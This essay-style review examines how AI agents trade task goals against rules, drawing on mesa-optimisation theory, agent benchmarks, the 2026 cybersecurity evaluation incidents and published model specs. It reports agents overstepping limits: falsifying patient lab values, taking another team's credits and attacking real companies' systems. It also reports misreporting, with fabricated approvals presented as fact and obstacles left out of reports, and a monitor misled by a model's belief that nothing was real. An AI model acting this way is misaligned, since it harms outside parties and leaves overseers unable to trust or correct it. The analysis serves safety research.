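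If the network does search, training selects it by a "base objective", and it selects its actions by its own "mesa-objective". The two only have to agree in the situations that came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. Similarly, if an inspector checked the gates after every practice release, the reservoir agent may have learned to keep its agreement with the farmers or only to satisfy inspectors.

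The paper presented this as a possibility and said that the conditions for it were very poorly understood. Its examples are mostly agents that learn from a reward alone, whereas today's language models are first trained to imitate people. But the paper is still right that whether a system optimises depends on its internal structure, so a record of good behaviour doesn't prove that it isn't optimising.

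Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces exactly the model that would best meet its objective, because the network has a limited size, its training data are only a sample, and the search stops before finding the best settings. They conclude that strong enough optimisation is liable to widen this gap until people lose control, partly because of instrumental convergence. The gap is well established, but their conclusion is less certain because the gap could also benefit people. A model trained for task success won't maximise it perfectly, and may keep norms that it learned from people.

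### When a target conflicts with a rule

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. One model, MiniMax's M2.7, treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors and replaced them with values between 5.1 and 7.5, although its instructions told it to recruit only patients who really qualified.

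Each of twelve models faced every scenario twice, once with an explicit demand for the result and once with only a reminder of how much depended on it. A panel of AI judges found intentional violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs, 21 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 63 per cent of Grok 4.20's. Nine of the twelve models had violation rates of 25 per cent or more. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own conduct afterwards, the models often called it unethical, so they apparently knew the norm they had broken.

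Violations are much rarer when an agent can succeed honestly. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. For example, an agent whose team is running out of cloud-computing credits can ask for more, cut back its services, or take credits from another team without finance approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

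Each task came in eight versions, which helps show what led the models to take shortcuts. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. An agent that traded the rule against the task at a fixed rate should break the rule more often when the task matters more. This result is therefore evidence against the models making such a trade-off, unless the wording failed to change how important they thought the task was.

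When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the task than if it didn't, as instrumental convergence would predict. Yet in 89 per cent of the cases that a later check confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first. This is closer to a satisficer that starts with ordinary plans than to a maximiser that searches for the best one. The danger comes when no ordinary plan is good enough. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

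In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

### Whose rule it is

The council's agreement with the farmers is in a file, and the official who asks the reservoir agent to keep the water level up may never mention it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters where an agent finds a rule. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, the agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule, which appears either in an internal document that the agent reads or in the user's own instructions. In one scenario, a research grant needs two signatures before payment and has only one. Everyone who could approve it is away, so the agent has to stop and report.

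Agents using twelve open models broke an average of 4.7 per cent of rules when the user stated them and 32.2 per cent when the same rules appeared in documents. When Lee and colleagues told the agents to see the task through, and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent.

Under this pressure, 98 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 89 per cent of a sample of such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

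The models seem to treat a rule as binding when it comes from the person they are working for, and more like an obstacle when it comes from somebody else. Memory probably doesn't explain the difference, because the agent read the user's rule in the first message and the document later, so it more often broke the rule it had read more recently. An agent that behaves this way has learned to please its user, which is a much narrower norm than keeping the organisation's agreements.

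Many of the agents also hid what they had done. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an email approval that nobody had given, submitted a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature, and presented the approval as fact in its final report.

The three tests produced very different rates:

| Test | What keeping the rule costs the agent | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Missing a performance target | 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 62.8% (Grok 4.20) |
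| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Little in most versions, because the official procedure works | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5) | 17.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Lee and colleagues, rule in a document and pressure to finish | Leaving the task unfinished | 1.0% (GLM 5.3) | 89.7% (gpt-oss-120b) |

GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, even when the official route was blocked, but it broke constraints in a fifth of Li and colleagues' runs. Good behavior in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good behavior in another. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so their rate, the highest in the table, may not apply to the most capable systems.

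### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Claude Opus 4.7, which had a perfect record in Li and colleagues' scenarios, was also one of four Claude models that broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it could attack.

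Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents as mostly operational failures. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that judgement and described two kinds of misalignment: reckless pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real.

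The norm here is that a security tester may attack only the systems in the exercise. The models may have broken it because they mistook outside systems for part of the exercise, or because they put finishing the task ahead of the norm. If it was a mistake, better evidence that the systems were outside the exercise should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this for the first three incidents by rerunning the models from points partway through and changing the information they received.

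Opus 4.7 looks like the clearer case of a mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but, because the company shared a name with the fictional one, assumed that it had agreed to take part. In reruns, the model acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. So the model followed the norm against attacking outsiders once it saw that the norm applied. But it raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it always conceded that nobody had. It lacked the norm of present care, which would have made it check first.

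Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one firm's credentials to enter that firm's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent of the evidence. In one rerun with stronger evidence, it admitted that the target might be real in 88 per cent of cases, up from 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before.

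The model stopped using its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of reruns. The norm still had some effect, because a model that pursued only the task would have ignored the statement that the system was live.

A third explanation fits the evidence better than the first two. A norm restrains an agent only after the agent judges that it applies, and Mythos 5's pursuit of the task seems to have distorted that judgment. In Vickers's terms, the fault lay in the reality judgment more than in the standard. This is a serious problem for any agent that relies on norms, because a capable agent can nearly always find a reason to treat its case as an exception.

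A second system could check the agent's judgement, provided it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if three turns of its own activity had followed. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, like the self-imitation that might explain the runaway choices in *BioBlue*.

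Giving models an acceptable way to fail also helped. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the test machine shut down, and went on to attack a neighbouring organisation. In reruns where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when the task became impossible, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's system.

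Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had aims beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did. Mythos 5 looked for money and opened accounts in other services, but only as steps towards finishing the exercise. So the incidents show instrumental behaviour in pursuit of a small, finite goal, without any general drive for power.

Such conduct may not require a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

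Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true. These findings come from the company that makes the models, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

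### What developers ask for

Developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The main documents include both norms the models should keep and aims they should serve.

| Document | Norms to keep | Aims to serve |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Stay within firm safety limits, follow social and professional norms | Help people pursue what matters to them |
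| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Accept shutdown, and fail a task before working around the rules | Finish tasks, but only within human control |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Never cross a few absolute limits, and don't undermine human oversight | Be helpful, and care about how things turn out for people |

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and it means serving other people's aims. Harm minimisation is part norm and part aim, because it covers both respecting fixed boundaries and weighing an action's foreseeable consequences. Professional norms come under care.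 According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), the revision also adds a principle that a model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. The models are therefore not given the most open-ended aim. Helping the user is a narrower aim, but it was also the excuse agents gave most often in Lee and colleagues' tests, so much depends on what a model does when the user's aim conflicts with someone else's rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

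Microsoft's draft comes closest of the three to describing a maintaining agent. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. An agent that followed it would have left the grant unpaid and the clinical trial short of patients. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so we can't yet tell from any model's behaviour whether it works.

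Anthropic's constitution comes closest to Pettit's distinction between honouring and promoting. Its absolute limits restrict what Claude itself does and are not aims for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help anyone build a biological weapon, but it doesn't have to do everything possible to prevent an attack. It must keep to a limit now even if that means somebody will later retrain it to cross one, which is the strict version of honouring that applies only to the present act. The limits can't conflict, because Claude can always keep all of them by declining to act. Most of the constitution relies on judgement and good values instead, which leaves room for the biased judgement that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

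OpenAI's tests of a recent model show that a new version can be better at keeping rules but worse at reporting honestly in some situations. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

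For the reservoir, such an omission could matter as much as a breach, because the council can't settle a conflict it never hears about. The improvement in conduct is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's system card reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

### The pull towards finished tasks

Customers buy agents to get work done, and an agent that often stops to ask is less useful to them. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks in which the model earned reward only by accepting failure. It trained a second version without those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small decline, so Anthropic released it.

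Anthropic now thinks that dropping the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor conduct. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of the half-finished model with a wider range of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The penalty for questions matters for the reservoir agent, which is meant to consult the council when its norms conflict. Anthropic penalised only unnecessary questions, but it is hard to teach a model to recognise them. For example, the council may want to be consulted about Friday's release but still be annoyed by the tenth question of the week.

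Prompts also push agents toward pursuing goals after training. Lee and colleagues note that prompts for agents commonly include an instruction to keep going until the task is done, and that guidance for developers recommends one. In their tests, agents under pressure to finish made a median of 41 tool calls per run instead of 22, and read more than three times as much text. Customers therefore pay more for persistent agents, presumably because these agents complete more tasks.

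Customers don't always want an agent to finish its task. A bank would rather have a late payment than an unauthorised one. But it notices an unfinished payment at once, while it may not discover a missing signature for months, especially if the agent reported that everything was in order. As long as broken rules are harder to notice than unfinished tasks, an agent that quietly breaks rules can look like the better product.

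Restraint may have smaller drawbacks than developers feared. Anthropic had dropped the impossible tasks partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. After further experiments, it no longer thinks they were particularly to blame.
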